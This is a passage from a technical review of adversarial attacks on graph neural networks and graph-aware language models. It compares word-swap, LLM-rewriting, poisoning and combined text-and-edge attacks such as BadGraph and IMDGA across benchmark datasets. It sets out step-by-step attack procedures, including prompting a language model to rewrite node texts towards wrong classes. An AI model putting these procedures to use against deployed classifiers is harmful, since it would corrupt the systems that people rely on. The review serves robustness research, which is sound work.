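4. Reject any version whose cosine similarity to the original description is below 0.70, and accept the remaining swap that raises the loss most.
5. Repeat until no swap helps, with at most eight edits per class.

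A ten-token description and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allow about 300,000 single-token swaps. One gradient computation scores them all, so the encoder has to run only on a shortlist of the best-scoring swaps. It still has to run on those because the scores assume a very small change to a token's vector, while a swap replaces that vector with another token's.

In an invented example, the description is "a paper about neural networks". The vector for "neural" is (1, 1), and the gradient at that vector is (0.5, −0.2). The last two columns show what the attacker finds after encoding each new description.

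| Replacement for "neural" | Vector | Estimated rise in loss | True rise | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social | (3, 1) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| brain | (2, 0) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| computer | (1.8, 0.9) | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.78 |

"Social" has the highest estimate but fails the similarity limit. "Brain" passes but does much less harm than estimated, so the attacker chooses "computer".

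These limits are looser than they seem. A cosine similarity of 0.70 allows the description's vector to turn by about 46 degrees, and descriptions of two different classes may well be more similar than that if they follow the same template. Eight edits are enough to replace every word in a description as short as "a paper about deep learning". The attacker must also be very well informed, since the attack requires the model's weights and the true classes of the test nodes.

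### One class description affects every node

Editing a paper's abstract changes that paper's vector and, through the graph network, those of papers nearby. A class description has a much wider effect. If $z_v$ is the vector of node $v$ and $t_c$ that of the description of class $c$, the model predicts

$$\hat y_v=\arg\max_c\ \cos(z_v,t_c).$$

The vector $t_c$ appears in this comparison for every node in the graph, so changing it changes every node's score for that class. The same is true of the gradient. If the model used plain dot products as scores, the gradient of the usual classification loss would be

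$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial t_c}=\sum_v\big(p_{v,c}-\mathbf 1\{y_v=c\}\big)\,z_v,$$

where $p_{v,c}$ is the probability that the model gives node $v$ for class $c$. The sum covers all the test nodes, so the attacker looks for an edit that harms them most in total.

Suppose the vectors lie in a plane, with class A's description at 0 degrees and class B's at 90. Each node gets the class whose description is closer in angle, so the boundary is at 45 degrees. If an attacker turns A's description 30 degrees away from B's, the boundary moves to 30 degrees, and every node between 30 and 45 degrees changes from A to B, however many there are. The edited description still has a similarity of 0.87 to the original, well above the limit.

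Editing both descriptions can do far more damage. If each turns 45.5 degrees towards the other, they pass each other, which reverses every prediction, yet both still satisfy the 0.70 limit. Real words do not allow such precise turns, and Kumar and Mishra removed at most 69% of accuracy by editing descriptions, the CiteSeer result mentioned earlier.

### Word swaps rarely survive a change of encoder

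An attacker who edits node texts may not know which encoder the victim model uses. To test how much this matters, Lei and colleagues ran TextFooler against a GCN with MiniLM features, then gave the same edited texts to models with other encoders. They used a perturbation rate of 0.4, which in their other text attacks on trained models means that 40% of the test nodes receive new text. The table shows the GCN's accuracy before and after the attack, with the relative loss in brackets.

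| Dataset | Victim uses MiniLM | Victim uses word counts | Victim uses RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 86.4 → 57.3 (34%) | 86.0 → 85.3 (1%) | 87.8 → 87.4 (0%) |
| CiteSeer | 75.8 → 50.8 (33%) | 73.9 → 73.0 (1%) | 75.6 → 75.2 (1%) |
| PubMed | 89.3 → 63.3 (29%) | 86.8 → 86.1 (1%) | 88.8 → 86.4 (3%) |
| WikiCS | 83.8 → 74.3 (11%) | 81.9 → 81.5 (0%) | 84.9 → 84.4 (1%) |
| Instagram | 65.1 → 52.9 (19%) | 63.1 → 63.1 (0%) | 66.8 → 66.1 (1%) |
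| Reddit | 67.0 → 53.8 (20%) | 60.2 → 60.5 (−1%) | 67.8 → 66.4 (2%) |
| History | 84.6 → 84.5 (0%) | 82.0 → 81.8 (0%) | 85.0 → 85.0 (0%) |

When the encoders match, the attack on Cora does close to the maximum possible damage. If each edit affected only its own node, editing 40% of the test papers could remove at most about 34.5 points of accuracy. The attack removed 29.0, so it made the GCN misclassify roughly five in six of the edited papers it had originally classified correctly. The same texts had almost no effect on accuracy with either of the other encoders.

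Two rows need caution. On WikiCS with MiniLM, the three runs had a standard deviation of 13.5 points, so the mean loss of 11% may not describe any of them. For example, the attack could have failed completely in two runs and lowered accuracy to about 55% in the third. On History, none of the nine models lost noticeable accuracy, even with the matching encoder, so the search seems to have found hardly any harmful edits there.

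The search method explains much of the failure to transfer. TextFooler tries many synonyms and keeps those that do the most damage when one particular encoder processes the text. Swaps that change the meaning would probably do damage with any encoder, but the similarity check removes most of them. The remaining swaps mostly exploit quirks of the attacked encoder. For example, MiniLM but not RoBERTa might place "net" unusually far from "network".

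Suppose, as a simplification, that the harm swaps do through MiniLM and through RoBERTa has the same spread and a correlation of $\rho$. A swap chosen because it does harm $h$ through MiniLM then has an expected harm of only $\rho h$ through RoBERTa. TextFooler also stops as soon as the predicted class changes, so its edits often push a node only just past the boundary. If they push it 1.2 times the necessary distance through MiniLM and $\rho$ is 0.1, they push it only 12% of the way through RoBERTa, and the node keeps its class. The accuracy loss can therefore fall to almost nothing even when some of the harm transfers.

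Changing the graph network protects far less than changing the text encoder. Lei and colleagues designed the texts to attack a GCN, but on Cora the same texts removed 26% of GAT's accuracy, 37% of APPNP's and 41% of GPRGNN's when those models kept the same text encoder, MiniLM.

Some damage does carry over to models that depend more on a node's own text. On Cora with RoBERTa features, the edited texts removed 6% of APPNP's accuracy and 15% of GNNGuard's, though GNNGuard lost only 2% with word counts. GNNGuard's filter can cut an edited node off from the neighbours that would have corrected its prediction. The near-zero losses in the table are therefore partly due to the GCN's averaging over neighbours, and RoBERTa seems to share more weaknesses with MiniLM than word counts do.

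An attacker who doesn't know the encoder can guess. If the Cora losses applied to any choice of encoder, an attacker guessing among three equally likely ones would expect to remove about 12% of the GCN's accuracy instead of 34%. The attacker could also accept only swaps that do harm through several encoders, though fewer swaps would qualify, and Lei and colleagues did not test this. If the victim returns probabilities for submitted texts, the attacker can run TextFooler on the victim without knowing the encoder, so a secret encoder protects a model mainly when the attacker cannot query it. Other options are to edit edges, since those attacks depend much less on the encoder, or to edit the text without trying to preserve its meaning.

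### Rewriting the whole text

Lei and colleagues took this last option for their main text attack because they wanted one that worked against every encoder. It uses GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, in the following steps:

1. Choose test nodes at random, favouring those with few links, until the budget of 40% is used up.
2. Collect each node's text, its class and the classes of its neighbours.
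3. Forbid the node's own class and all of its neighbours' classes. If this leaves no class, aim for the one least common among the neighbours.
4. Ask the language model for a text of similar length that is as different as possible from the original and avoids the forbidden classes.
5. Check the length and the apparent class of the result, then encode it in place of the original.

This needs no gradients and no access to the victim, but it does require the true class of each node.

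The attack's instructions can conflict on graphs with only two classes. Instagram users have many links, so a user's neighbours will often include both classes. The attack then targets the less common one, which may be the user's own class, but the prompt also requires the new text to avoid that class. This may be one reason the losses on Instagram and Reddit are fairly small.

TextFooler and MAYA are designed to keep the original label correct, but a rewrite deliberately changes the subject, so the label may no longer be right. A paper largely consists of its text, so a complete rewrite arguably creates a different paper. But a camera lens is still a lens if the seller describes it as a tripod, and a model that classifies it as a lens from the neighbouring products is right. The losses on the Photo dataset are therefore easier to interpret as damage than those on Cora.

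The next table shows how much accuracy a GCN lost to rewriting with each encoder.

| Dataset | Word counts | MiniLM | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 4% | 7% | 8% |
| CiteSeer | 18% | 23% | 22% |
| PubMed | 6% | 12% | 10% |
| WikiCS | 4% | 20% | 14% |
| Instagram | 3% | 9% | 5% |
| Reddit | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| History | 5% | 10% | 7% |
| Photo | 7% | 14% | 14% |

Rewriting the text lowers the GCN's accuracy with all three encoders. The losses are modest given that 40% of the test nodes have text on the wrong subject, because most of their neighbours still point to the original class. The losses are largest on CiteSeer, where a paper has few neighbours to outweigh its text.

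With MiniLM on Cora, replacing a node's whole text removed 7% of the GCN's accuracy, while TextFooler's much smaller edits removed 34%. The gap is surprising, especially as the replacement attack favours nodes with few links, whose own text should count for more. TextFooler probably does more damage because it tests its edits on the GCN and keeps editing until the prediction changes. In the replacement attack, GPT-4o-mini writes one plausible text about another subject without checking whether it outweighs the neighbours' influence on the prediction. An attacker who can test edits on the target model needs to change far less text.

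Accuracy fell least with word counts on all eight datasets. On five of them, the GCN was also more accurate after the attack with word counts than with either language model. On Cora, one of the five, it scored 82.7% with word counts and 81.1% with RoBERTa. Under edge attacks, language-model features usually reduced the loss. Text attacks may hurt language-model features more because a better encoder represents the new, misleading subject more clearly. Word counts may also capture few of the rewritten text's words, which would leave a weak vector that the neighbours easily outweigh.

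### When the edited texts are training data

The attacks so far edited texts after the model had trained on clean ones. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* puts edited texts into the training data and measures accuracy on the whole test set. It tests DeepWordBug, BERT-Attack and MAYA, and finds MAYA the most harmful. The table shows the relative accuracy losses of a GCN under MAYA. As with the edge attacks on these four datasets, the language-model column gives the mean over eight encoders, with the range in brackets.

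| Dataset | Older features | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.6% | 0.1% (−1.0 to 1.2) |
| PubMed | 0.8% | 1.2% (−2.0 to 4.7) |
| Ogbn-products | 1.4% | 0.7% (0.1 to 1.2) |
| Tape-arxiv23 | 7.9% | 3.8% (0.2 to 6.2) |

The 7.9% loss on Tape-arxiv23 is the largest for any of the three graph networks with the older features. The largest loss for any combination is 9.2%, for GAT on PubMed with ModernBERT, a recent language-model encoder. Several combinations became more accurate. For example, GraphSAGE with ModernBERT improved by 3.4% on Cora with DeepWordBug's typos in the training data.

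The paper concludes that language-model features are more robust than older ones to text poisoning too. On PubMed, they gave higher accuracy after the attack, but most lost a larger share of their original accuracy than weighted word counts did. This was true of six of the eight language-model encoders with GCN, and of seven of the eight with both GAT and GraphSAGE.

It also concludes that text attacks are much weaker than edge attacks, comparing the 7.9% maximum with 15.5% for Metattack. It suggests that a graph network absorbs much of a text edit by averaging over neighbours. This is plausible, but the two attacks also differed greatly in what they could change. The text edits changed only the training nodes, a tenth of each graph, and left the test nodes' texts clean, while Metattack could change 20% of all edges, including those around test nodes.

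MAYA was also not designed for poisoning. It searches for paraphrases that a trained model misclassifies, and these can be useful training data if they are labeled correctly. Adversarial training works in much the same way, which may explain why some models improved. A text attack designed to damage training might do more harm.

Rewriting is a harsher test because it makes the training texts contradict their labels. Lei and colleagues rewrote 80% of the training texts, or about 8% of all nodes. The GCN lost between 6% and 9% of its accuracy on CiteSeer, depending on the encoder, but at most slightly over 1% on the other six datasets. Most neighbours of a rewritten training paper still have their original text, so the sum of features that the GCN learns from stays close to what it should be for that paper's label.

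GNNGuard, which can discard those neighbours if they no longer resemble the rewritten paper, did much worse on CiteSeer. With word counts, its accuracy fell from 71.2% to 18.0%. It had exactly the same accuracy with MiniLM and RoBERTa, which suggests it was assigning every paper to the same class. On the other six datasets, it lost less than 7%.

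## Which models fall to edges, which to text, and do combined edits do more?

GNNGuard's filter protects it against edge edits but makes it more vulnerable to rewritten text. Lei and colleagues found that the models they tested that withstood edge edits tended to lose a lot of accuracy to text edits, and vice versa.

No fixed weighting of a node's own text and its neighbours protects a model against both text and edge attacks if each attack can fully reverse the evidence it targets. Suppose the text has weight $w$, the neighbours together have weight $1-w$, and all of this evidence starts at +1. If an attacker rewrites the text so that it counts as −1, the score becomes $(1-w)-w=1-2w$, which is positive only if $w$ is below one half. If the attacker instead turns all of the neighbours' evidence to −1, the score becomes $2w-1$, which is positive only if $w$ is above one half. To withstand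 either attack, a model would have to determine for each node which evidence to trust. The conflict is milder in practice because an edge budget rarely allows an attacker to replace all of a node's neighbours.

The next table shows relative accuracy losses, averaged over the eight datasets on which Lei and colleagues ran both attacks. One attack changed 20% of the edges, and the other rewrote the text of 40% of the test nodes. The graph neural networks use RoBERTa features. GraphGPT is a GraphLLM trained on written instructions.

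| Model | Mean loss, edge edits | Mean loss, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 22% | 10% |
| GAT | 18% | 10% |
| LLaGA | 10% | 13% |
| APPNP | 9% | 28% |
| GraphGPT | 4% | 18% |
| SFT-neighbor | 4% | 23% |
| GNNGuard | 3% | 30% |

The two budgets are not equivalent, so readers can use the table to rank models within a column but not to tell which kind of edit is more dangerous. The experimenters designed the edge edits using the GCN, so the edge column makes every other model look more robust than it is.

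The trade-off does not simply divide graph neural networks from language models. APPNP contains no large language model, but it mixes each node's own prediction back in at every step, and it loses more accuracy to rewritten text than SFT-neighbor does. LLaGA is a GraphLLM, but it receives its neighbours as vectors and loses more than twice as much accuracy to edge edits as the two GraphLLMs below it.

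### How many rewritten nodes keep their class?

SFT-neighbor is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B that reads the texts of up to six neighbours. On CiteSeer, it classified 76.2% of the test papers correctly on clean data, 71.5% after the edge edits and 43.8% after the rewriting. If it had misclassified every rewritten paper and lost no others, it would have kept 60% of its clean accuracy, or 45.7%, so the rewriting did about as much damage as it could. The 1.9-point difference between 45.7% and 43.8% is smaller than the standard deviation across the three runs.

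The same calculation gives very different results on the other two citation networks. On Cora, the benchmark is 53.0% but SFT-neighbor kept 75.7%. On PubMed, the benchmark is 57.0% and it kept 72.3%. Dividing the accuracy above the benchmark by the accuracy at stake estimates the share of rewritten papers that the model still got right, among those it would otherwise have classified correctly:

$$s=\frac{A_{\text{atk}}-0.6\,A_{\text{clean}}}{0.4\,A_{\text{clean}}}.$$

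| Model | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81% | 46% | 76% |
| SFT-neighbor | 64% | −6% | 40% |
| GNNGuard | 5% | −19% | 32% |

A negative value means the model lost more accuracy than the rewritten papers alone can explain. Some untouched papers may have changed class because their neighbours' text changed, or the rewritten papers may have been easier than average to classify before the rewrite.

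GNNGuard's row helps explain SFT-neighbor's. On Cora, GNNGuard still classified almost none of the rewritten papers correctly, so the new texts were convincing, and SFT-neighbor probably got most of its 64% by reading the neighbours. On PubMed, GNNGuard still classified a third of the rewritten papers correctly even though it discards dissimilar neighbours, and neighbours barely help the language model there. A more likely explanation than help from neighbours is that some rewritten papers still resembled their original class, since all three of PubMed's classes concern diabetes.

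CiteSeer's papers have few neighbours, but the GCN kept 46% of the rewritten ones, so the links contained useful evidence that SFT-neighbor did not use. SFT-neighbor also fell to its benchmark on WikiCS, despite the many links per article, while the GCN kept about two thirds of the articles at stake. Fine-tuning may not teach a model to rely on neighbours when the node's own text is nearly always enough. Neighbours raised SFT-neighbor's clean accuracy much more on Cora than on CiteSeer or WikiCS. Photo doesn't fit this explanation, because neighbours helped even more there but SFT-neighbor kept only 32% of the rewritten products at stake.

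Lei and colleagues found similar results when they replaced Mistral-7B with three other language models of about eight billion parameters. On CiteSeer, the four models scored between 71.5% and 74.3% after edge edits, and between 42.1% and 44.6% after rewriting.

The choice of neighbours in the prompt can also make a model more resistant to edge edits but less resistant to text rewriting, or the reverse. SFT-neighbor's prompt normally includes the six neighbours with the most links. A version with randomly chosen neighbours kept less accuracy on Cora under edge edits (79.1% against 82.4%) but more under rewriting (78.6% against 75.7%). Attacks on a GCN gain most from false links to nodes with few links of their own, so choosing well-connected neighbours may filter out some of these false links. However, the gaps are about as large as the variation between runs, and the pattern does not hold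 on every dataset.

### Poisoned GraphLLMs

Lei and colleagues conclude that GraphLLMs are more vulnerable to poisoning than graph neural networks, and their results clearly support this for text. After they rewrote 80% of the training texts on CiteSeer, SFT-neighbor's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 46.4%, a relative loss of 36%, while a GCN with RoBERTa features lost 7%. On PubMed, SFT-neighbor lost less than 1%. PubMed's larger training set still contained about 390 untouched papers, which may have been enough to learn from, while CiteSeer's contained about 64.

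A fine-tuned language model is not generally easier to poison through edges than a plain GCN, though the evidence is mixed. SFT-neighbor lost 12% on Cora, 2% on PubMed and 3% on History, while the GCN lost 17%, 10% and 18%. On Reddit, SFT-neighbor lost 21% and the GCN 17%. APPNP lost only 5% on Cora, less than either model.

### Other tests of GraphLLMs

In *TrustGLM*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested the GraphLLMs LLaGA, GraphPrompter and GraphTranslator. Their text attacks, HLBB and TextHoaxer, replace words with near-synonyms and need only the model's predicted class. They designed the edge edits on a surrogate GCN, using Nettack to produce a separate edited graph for each test node and a global block attack to produce one for the whole test set.

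The table shows the relative accuracy losses, taking the more harmful of the two text attacks in each case.

| Dataset | Model | Clean (%) | Text | Nettack | Global edge attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | LLaGA | 87.8 | 47% | 43% | 15% |
| Cora | GraphPrompter | 67.7 | 39% | 11% | 4% |
| PubMed | LLaGA | 89.0 | 29% | 36% | 8% |
| PubMed | GraphPrompter | 94.4 | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Ogbn-products | LLaGA | 73.1 | 37% | 59% | 13% |
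| Ogbn-products | GraphPrompter | 80.0 | 30% | 3% | 1% |

GraphPrompter fits the trade-off well, losing much accuracy to text attacks and little to edge attacks. LLaGA loses heavily to both. In Zhang and colleagues' results, LLaGA resisted each text attack less well than GraphPrompter on three of four datasets, although they write that it resists them better. They also call text attacks the most effective across models, but Nettack did more damage to LLaGA on PubMed and Ogbn-products. We can learn little from GraphTranslator's losses because its accuracy on Cora was only 24.5% before any attack.

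On Cora, the two studies measured similar losses from similar attacks. A global edge attack removed 15% of LLaGA's accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 13% in Lei and colleagues' tests. Nettack removed much more because it concentrated its edits on one node at a time. On ArXiv, however, the global attack removed 38% in the first study and 5% in the second. The studies used different versions of the attack, but that does not obviously explain such a large gap.

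The text results differ because the studies used different attacks. Zhang and colleagues attacked a sample of the correctly classified nodes and reported the accuracy that would remain if every node were attacked. Lei and colleagues rewrote the text of only 40% of the nodes, which removed 5% of LLaGA's accuracy on Cora. Scaled up to all nodes, that loss would be roughly 13%, still far below the 47% in Zhang and colleagues' results. The gap is consistent with the tests on a GCN, where TextFooler did more damage than rewriting.

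Zhang and colleagues also changed the list of class names in the prompt. Shuffling the names lowered GraphPrompter's accuracy on an Amazon network of computer products from 78.3% to 57.8%. Adding an equal number of unrelated class names before the real ones lowered it to 20.9%. The added names lowered LLaGA's accuracy less, from 87.4% to 77.7%. As with class descriptions, an outside attacker could rarely make these edits.

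Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Graphs with Large Language Models*, also tested edge and text attacks, using six datasets from three domains. Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-Aware Large Language Models*, used four datasets from one domain and included poisoning. In *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite Guo and colleagues for the finding that edge attacks are less effective against graph learning based on language models. This finding matches the results for GraphPrompter and SFT-neighbor but not LLaGA, so how a model takes in a node's neighbours seems to matter more than whether it contains a language model.

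Lei and colleagues object that these two studies and *TrustGLM* ran evasion attacks in the transductive setting, where a model can look robust by memorising the clean graph. They also object that the studies included models with much lower clean accuracy than ordinary supervised models, which makes comparisons of robustness unreliable.

### BadGraph: one wrong class for both edits

An attacker who doesn't know whether a model relies on text or neighbours could edit both. BadGraph, the attack that Chen and colleagues propose, uses a language model to choose edits that point towards the same wrong class. It needs no access to the victim. For each target node:

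1. A graph neural network converts every node into a vector, and the attacker keeps the five nodes least similar to the target.
2. A language model explains why the target's neighbours are linked to it and picks the most relevant one. The attacker deletes that link.
3. The language model picks the least related of the five candidates, and the attacker links it to the target.
4. The language model takes a keyword from the new neighbour's text and works it into the target's text, keeping some of the original words.

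In one example, BadGraph targets a paper on separating mixed signals by removing its link to another paper on the same method and adding a link to one on type systems in genetic programming. The procedure takes two queries to the language model and costs about $0.0009 per node.

For text, Chen and colleagues gave the attacked models only paper titles or, where available, product names, so rewriting a title changes all of a paper's own text. They edited every target node and measured accuracy only on those nodes. The next table shows the results for DeepSeek-V3, a large language model that classified nodes from a prompt without fine-tuning.

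| Dataset | Clean (%) | Text only (%) | Edges only (%) | Both (%) | Relative loss, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 71.85 | 25.55 | 67.03 | 17.03 | 76.3% |
| ArXiv | 64.60 | 44.30 | 55.55 | 22.90 | 64.6% |
| Ogbn-products | 77.10 | 60.20 | 75.20 | 55.80 | 27.6% |

The 76.3% loss on Cora is the largest drop that Chen and colleagues highlight, and most of it came from the text edits. Those alone removed 64% of DeepSeek's accuracy, and adding the edge edits lowered it by another 8.5 points. Many of these errors are debatable, because relying on the new keyword is reasonable when the model is given only a title. Combining the edits mattered much more on ArXiv, where they removed 20 and 9 points separately and 42 together.

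The combined loss also exceeded the sum of the separate losses in all 45 combinations of graph neural network, text encoder and dataset. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a node's class depends on a majority vote between its own text and two neighbours, and all three favour class A. If the attacker only rewrites the text to favour class B, or only replaces one neighbour with a node of class B, A still wins by two votes to one. If the attacker does both, B wins by two votes to one.

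The combined attack also makes more changes, because it rewrites the text and alters two edges, while each separate attack does only one of these. Chen and colleagues did not test whether altering more edges alone would do as well.

They tested whether the two edits have to agree by basing the text edit on a different node from the new neighbour. This keeps the amount of change about the same. In the voting example, the text might then favour B while the new neighbour favours C, so A, B and C each get one vote. The table shows accuracy on Cora with features from Sentence-BERT, a language-model encoder. GIN and TAGCN are two more graph neural networks.

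| Model | Clean (%) | Text only (%) | Edges only (%) | Both, different nodes (%) | Both, same node (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.11 | 80.15 | 78.07 | 63.93 | 56.00 |
| GraphSAGE | 86.00 | 64.30 | 70.15 | 62.59 | 39.93 |
| GIN | 85.70 | 77.70 | 76.00 | 71.04 | 47.04 |
| TAGCN | 88.22 | 79.04 | 83.26 | 77.11 | 51.19 |
| RobustGCN | 87.33 | 80.30 | 79.11 | 71.63 | 56.67 |

When the edits agree, the combined attack lowers accuracy by 22 to 29 points more than the better of the two separate attacks. When they disagree, the advantage is about two points for GraphSAGE and TAGCN and 14 points for the GCN. Much of BadGraph's advantage over a single kind of edit therefore comes from agreement between the edits, including nearly all of it for GraphSAGE and TAGCN.

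### IMDGA: delete links where text edits fail

IMDGA, the attack by Fan and colleagues, edits the text first and deletes links only if the target keeps its class. It uses the model's outputs but not its weights. To choose words, it estimates each word's Shapley value, which is the word's average effect over all the ways of masking the other words:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq W\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[f(S)-f(S\cup\{i\})\big].$$

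$W$ is the set of $m$ words in the node's text, and $f(S)$ is the total probability the model gives to the correct classes of the node and its neighbours when the words in $S$ are masked.

Suppose a graph has one node, whose text is two words, "neural" and "network". The correct class has a probability of 0.9 with no masking, 0.6 with "neural" masked, 0.7 with "network" masked and 0.2 with both masked. Masking "neural" lowers the probability by 0.3 if "network" is present and by 0.5 if it is not, so the Shapley value of "neural" is the average, 0.4. The value for "network" is 0.3. TextFooler deletes one word at a time, so it would score the words 0.3 and 0.2, which leaves out the extra drop from removing both. The number of possible masks doubles with each added word, so IMDGA tests only a sample of them.

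A language model then proposes replacements for the most important words. IMDGA scores each replacement by how close it brings the node and its neighbours to a change of predicted class. If the target's predicted class hasn't changed, the attack estimates Shapley values for nearby links and deletes those that most support the current predictions.

The next table gives the share of originally correct targets that the attack made the model misclassify, using Sentence-BERT features.

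| Version of the attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, no link deletions | 30% | 33% | 24% |
| Chosen words, no link deletions | 66% | 62% | 59% |
| Chosen words and link deletions | 92% | 95% | 85% |

Choosing the words carefully raised the success rate by a factor of about two or more. Deleting links then changed the class of 64% to 86% of the targets that the text edits had failed to change. But under this design the combined attack can only add successes to the text attack. Fan and colleagues did not report an edge-only version, so their results don't show whether deletions alone would have done just as well.

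These success rates also overstate the accuracy lost across a whole test set. In the main experiment on Cora, IMDGA succeeded on 95% of its targets but attacked only about a quarter of the correctly classified papers, so overall accuracy fell from 82.1% to 61.5%, a relative loss of 25%.

### Why joint edits did not help against foundation models

Kumar and Mishra found that joint edits to graph foundation models were only as effective as the best single kind of edit. This seems to contradict BadGraph and IMDGA, but differences in models, objectives and budgets could explain much of the conflict.

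Some foundation models depend so heavily on one input that editing a second does little more damage. Kumar and Mishra's feature attack alone removed most of GraphAny's accuracy on Cora and PubMed. OpenGraph relies on the adjacency matrix, so editing text or features may add little there. DeepSeek showed a weaker form of this pattern on Ogbn-products, where adding edge edits to the text edits lowered accuracy by only 4.4 points. A GCN uses both a node's text and its neighbours, so an attacker has more to gain from changing both.

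The attacks' objectives also differ. BadGraph chooses a wrong class for each node and aims both edits at it. Kumar and Mishra's attacks on features and class descriptions instead raise the total classification loss over many nodes. If their joint attack works the same way, its edits may not favour the same wrong class, and combining them may then add little. BadGraph's mismatched edits left GraphSAGE's accuracy at 62.59%, compared with 64.30% after text edits alone.

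Larger budgets probably explain part of the difference too, because BadGraph and IMDGA add edge edits on top of a full text attack. A joint attack that had to split a fixed budget between text and edges would have a harder task. But a larger budget is not always enough, because the mismatched edits involved about as many changes as BadGraph's coordinated edits and did 8 to 26 points less damage. The best-supported explanation is that joint edits do more when the model uses both inputs and both kinds of edit push it towards the same wrong answer.

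## How much of a model's fragility can be reached through its inputs?

Kumar and Mishra attacked six graph foundation models by moving vectors inside the shared representation, and they also attacked five of the six through their inputs. The losses from the internal attacks are upper bounds on the harm that input edits could do through those vectors.

### Six models attacked from outside and inside

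OpenGraph (Xia, Kao and Huang, 2024) computes a vector for each node from the adjacency matrix, then uses a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to make the prediction. It treats the classes as extra nodes, so classifying a node means predicting which class node it should link to.

*AnyGraph* (2024) describes a model that compresses edges and features in a similar way, then picks one of several small networks to make the prediction. Kumar and Mishra tested it on predicting missing links, so its losses are drops in Recall@20, the share of a node's true links that appear among the model's top twenty guesses. The model in *GFT* (2024) arranges each node's neighbours, their neighbours and so on as a tree. It turns the tree into a vector and replaces that vector with the nearest entries in a codebook.

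| Model | Input edited | Peak input loss | Mean input loss | Internal bound | Peak ÷ bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphAny | Node features | 98% | 76% | 99% | 99% |
| ZeroG | Class descriptions | 69% | 32% | 100% | 69% |
| OFA | Class descriptions | 63% | 59% | 100% | 63% |
| AnyGraph | Edges | 47% | 31% | 82% | 57% |
| OpenGraph | Edges | 30% | 17% | 99% | 30% |
| GFT | None | – | – | 71% | – |

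The ratios in the last column divide one of Kumar and Mishra's figures by another and are not given in their paper. For four of the five models the bound is 99% or 100%, so the ratio is almost the same as the input loss. The two figures can also come from different datasets. OpenGraph's 30% comes from PubMed, while its bound comes from Cora, where moving the vectors cut accuracy from 75% to 1%. The edge attack in this table removed only 4% on Cora, so the ratio for that dataset alone is 4%.

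GFT has no ratio because Kumar and Mishra did not build an input attack on it. Its trees are made of links and node texts, which outsiders can edit, so the missing ratio is not evidence that GFT is safe. Its internal bound is 71% on ArXiv, 49% on Cora, 16% on WikiCS and 4% on PubMed. The codebook seems to be the weak point, because accuracy recovered when Kumar and Mishra forced every node to keep its original codebook entries during the attack.

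### Class descriptions and the two social graphs

Kumar and Mishra give both figures for ZeroG and OFA on each dataset. The input edits are the word swaps in class descriptions discussed earlier.

| Model | Dataset | Input loss | Internal bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroG | Cora | 32% | 78% | 41% |
| ZeroG | CiteSeer | 69% | 100% | 69% |
| ZeroG | PubMed | 57% | 100% | 57% |
| ZeroG | Instagram | 0% | 100% | 0% |
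| ZeroG | Reddit | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| OFA | Cora | 54% | 96% | 56% |
| OFA | PubMed | 63% | 100% | 63% |

Kumar and Mishra describe the citation results as near the bound, which is generous for ratios between 41% and 69%.

The zeros on the social graphs are harder to interpret. Kumar and Mishra say they do not reflect a failed search, because moving the class vectors without any limit removed only 2% of accuracy on one graph and 0.3% on the other. But both graphs have two classes, so swapping the two class vectors would reverse every prediction and turn an accuracy of $a$ into $1-a$. If the largest possible loss is 2% of accuracy, the clean accuracy can be at most 50.5%. Either the model's accuracy on these graphs was already close to chance, so there was little to remove, or the search did not find the swap.

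The 100% bound there comes from moving the nodes' vectors instead. Kumar and Mishra say that no text edit corresponds to such a change. However, Instagram users write their own profiles, and rewriting a profile does move the user's vector, though less freely than changing the vector directly. Kumar and Mishra report no test of this.

These results may also not describe the real OFA and ZeroG. In *One for All* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023), OFA attaches class nodes to the graph and a trained graph network reads everything together. Kumar and Mishra replaced that network with a plain comparison of text vectors. *ZeroG* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lightly fine-tunes its language model and combines each node's vector with those of its neighbours. Kumar and Mishra switched off the fine-tuning and a step called belief propagation, which passes information along links. If links hardly mattered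 in this reduced version, that would also explain why adding edge edits to text edits did no further damage to ZeroG.

In *ZeroGAR*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the official versions of both models. They used a GCN to design edge edits, allowing up to five per target node on Cora and CiteSeer, ten on Instagram and History, and thirty on WikiCS. In a separate attack, they injected new nodes, each with its own text, enlarging the graph by 4% to 12%. The table shows ZeroG's losses at the largest budgets.

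| Dataset | Clean (%) | Edge edits | Injected nodes | Class descriptions (Kumar and Mishra) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 52.0 | 55% | 26% | 32% |
| CiteSeer | 52.7 | 30% | 40% | 69% |
| Instagram | 56.5 | 64% | 37% | 0% |
| History | 37.6 | 69% | 88% | – |
| WikiCS | 37.6 | 32% | 25% | – |

On the Instagram dataset, where class descriptions had no effect, edge edits cut ZeroG's accuracy from 56.5% to 20.1%. A ratio of zero for one kind of input is therefore weak evidence about the others. The edit budgets were large, but the attacker never used ZeroG itself to design the edits.

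OFA's results are much less informative because the official version performed badly on clean data. It classified 26% of Cora's papers correctly, 10% of the articles on WikiCS, which has ten classes, and 0.3% of the books in a graph with 24 classes. Its loss of 7% to edge edits on Cora therefore does not show that it is robust. No experiment so far has measured well how much damage input edits can do to OFA, since one replaced its decoder and in the other its accuracy was already low before the edits.

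In *ZeroGAR*, the same edge edits caused average accuracy losses of 10% for G2P2, 21% for GraphCLIP and 40% for ZeroG, although all three compare node vectors with class-description vectors. For text models, these results don't support Kumar and Mishra's conclusion that the type of shared representation largely determines the outcome.

### Three models or four?

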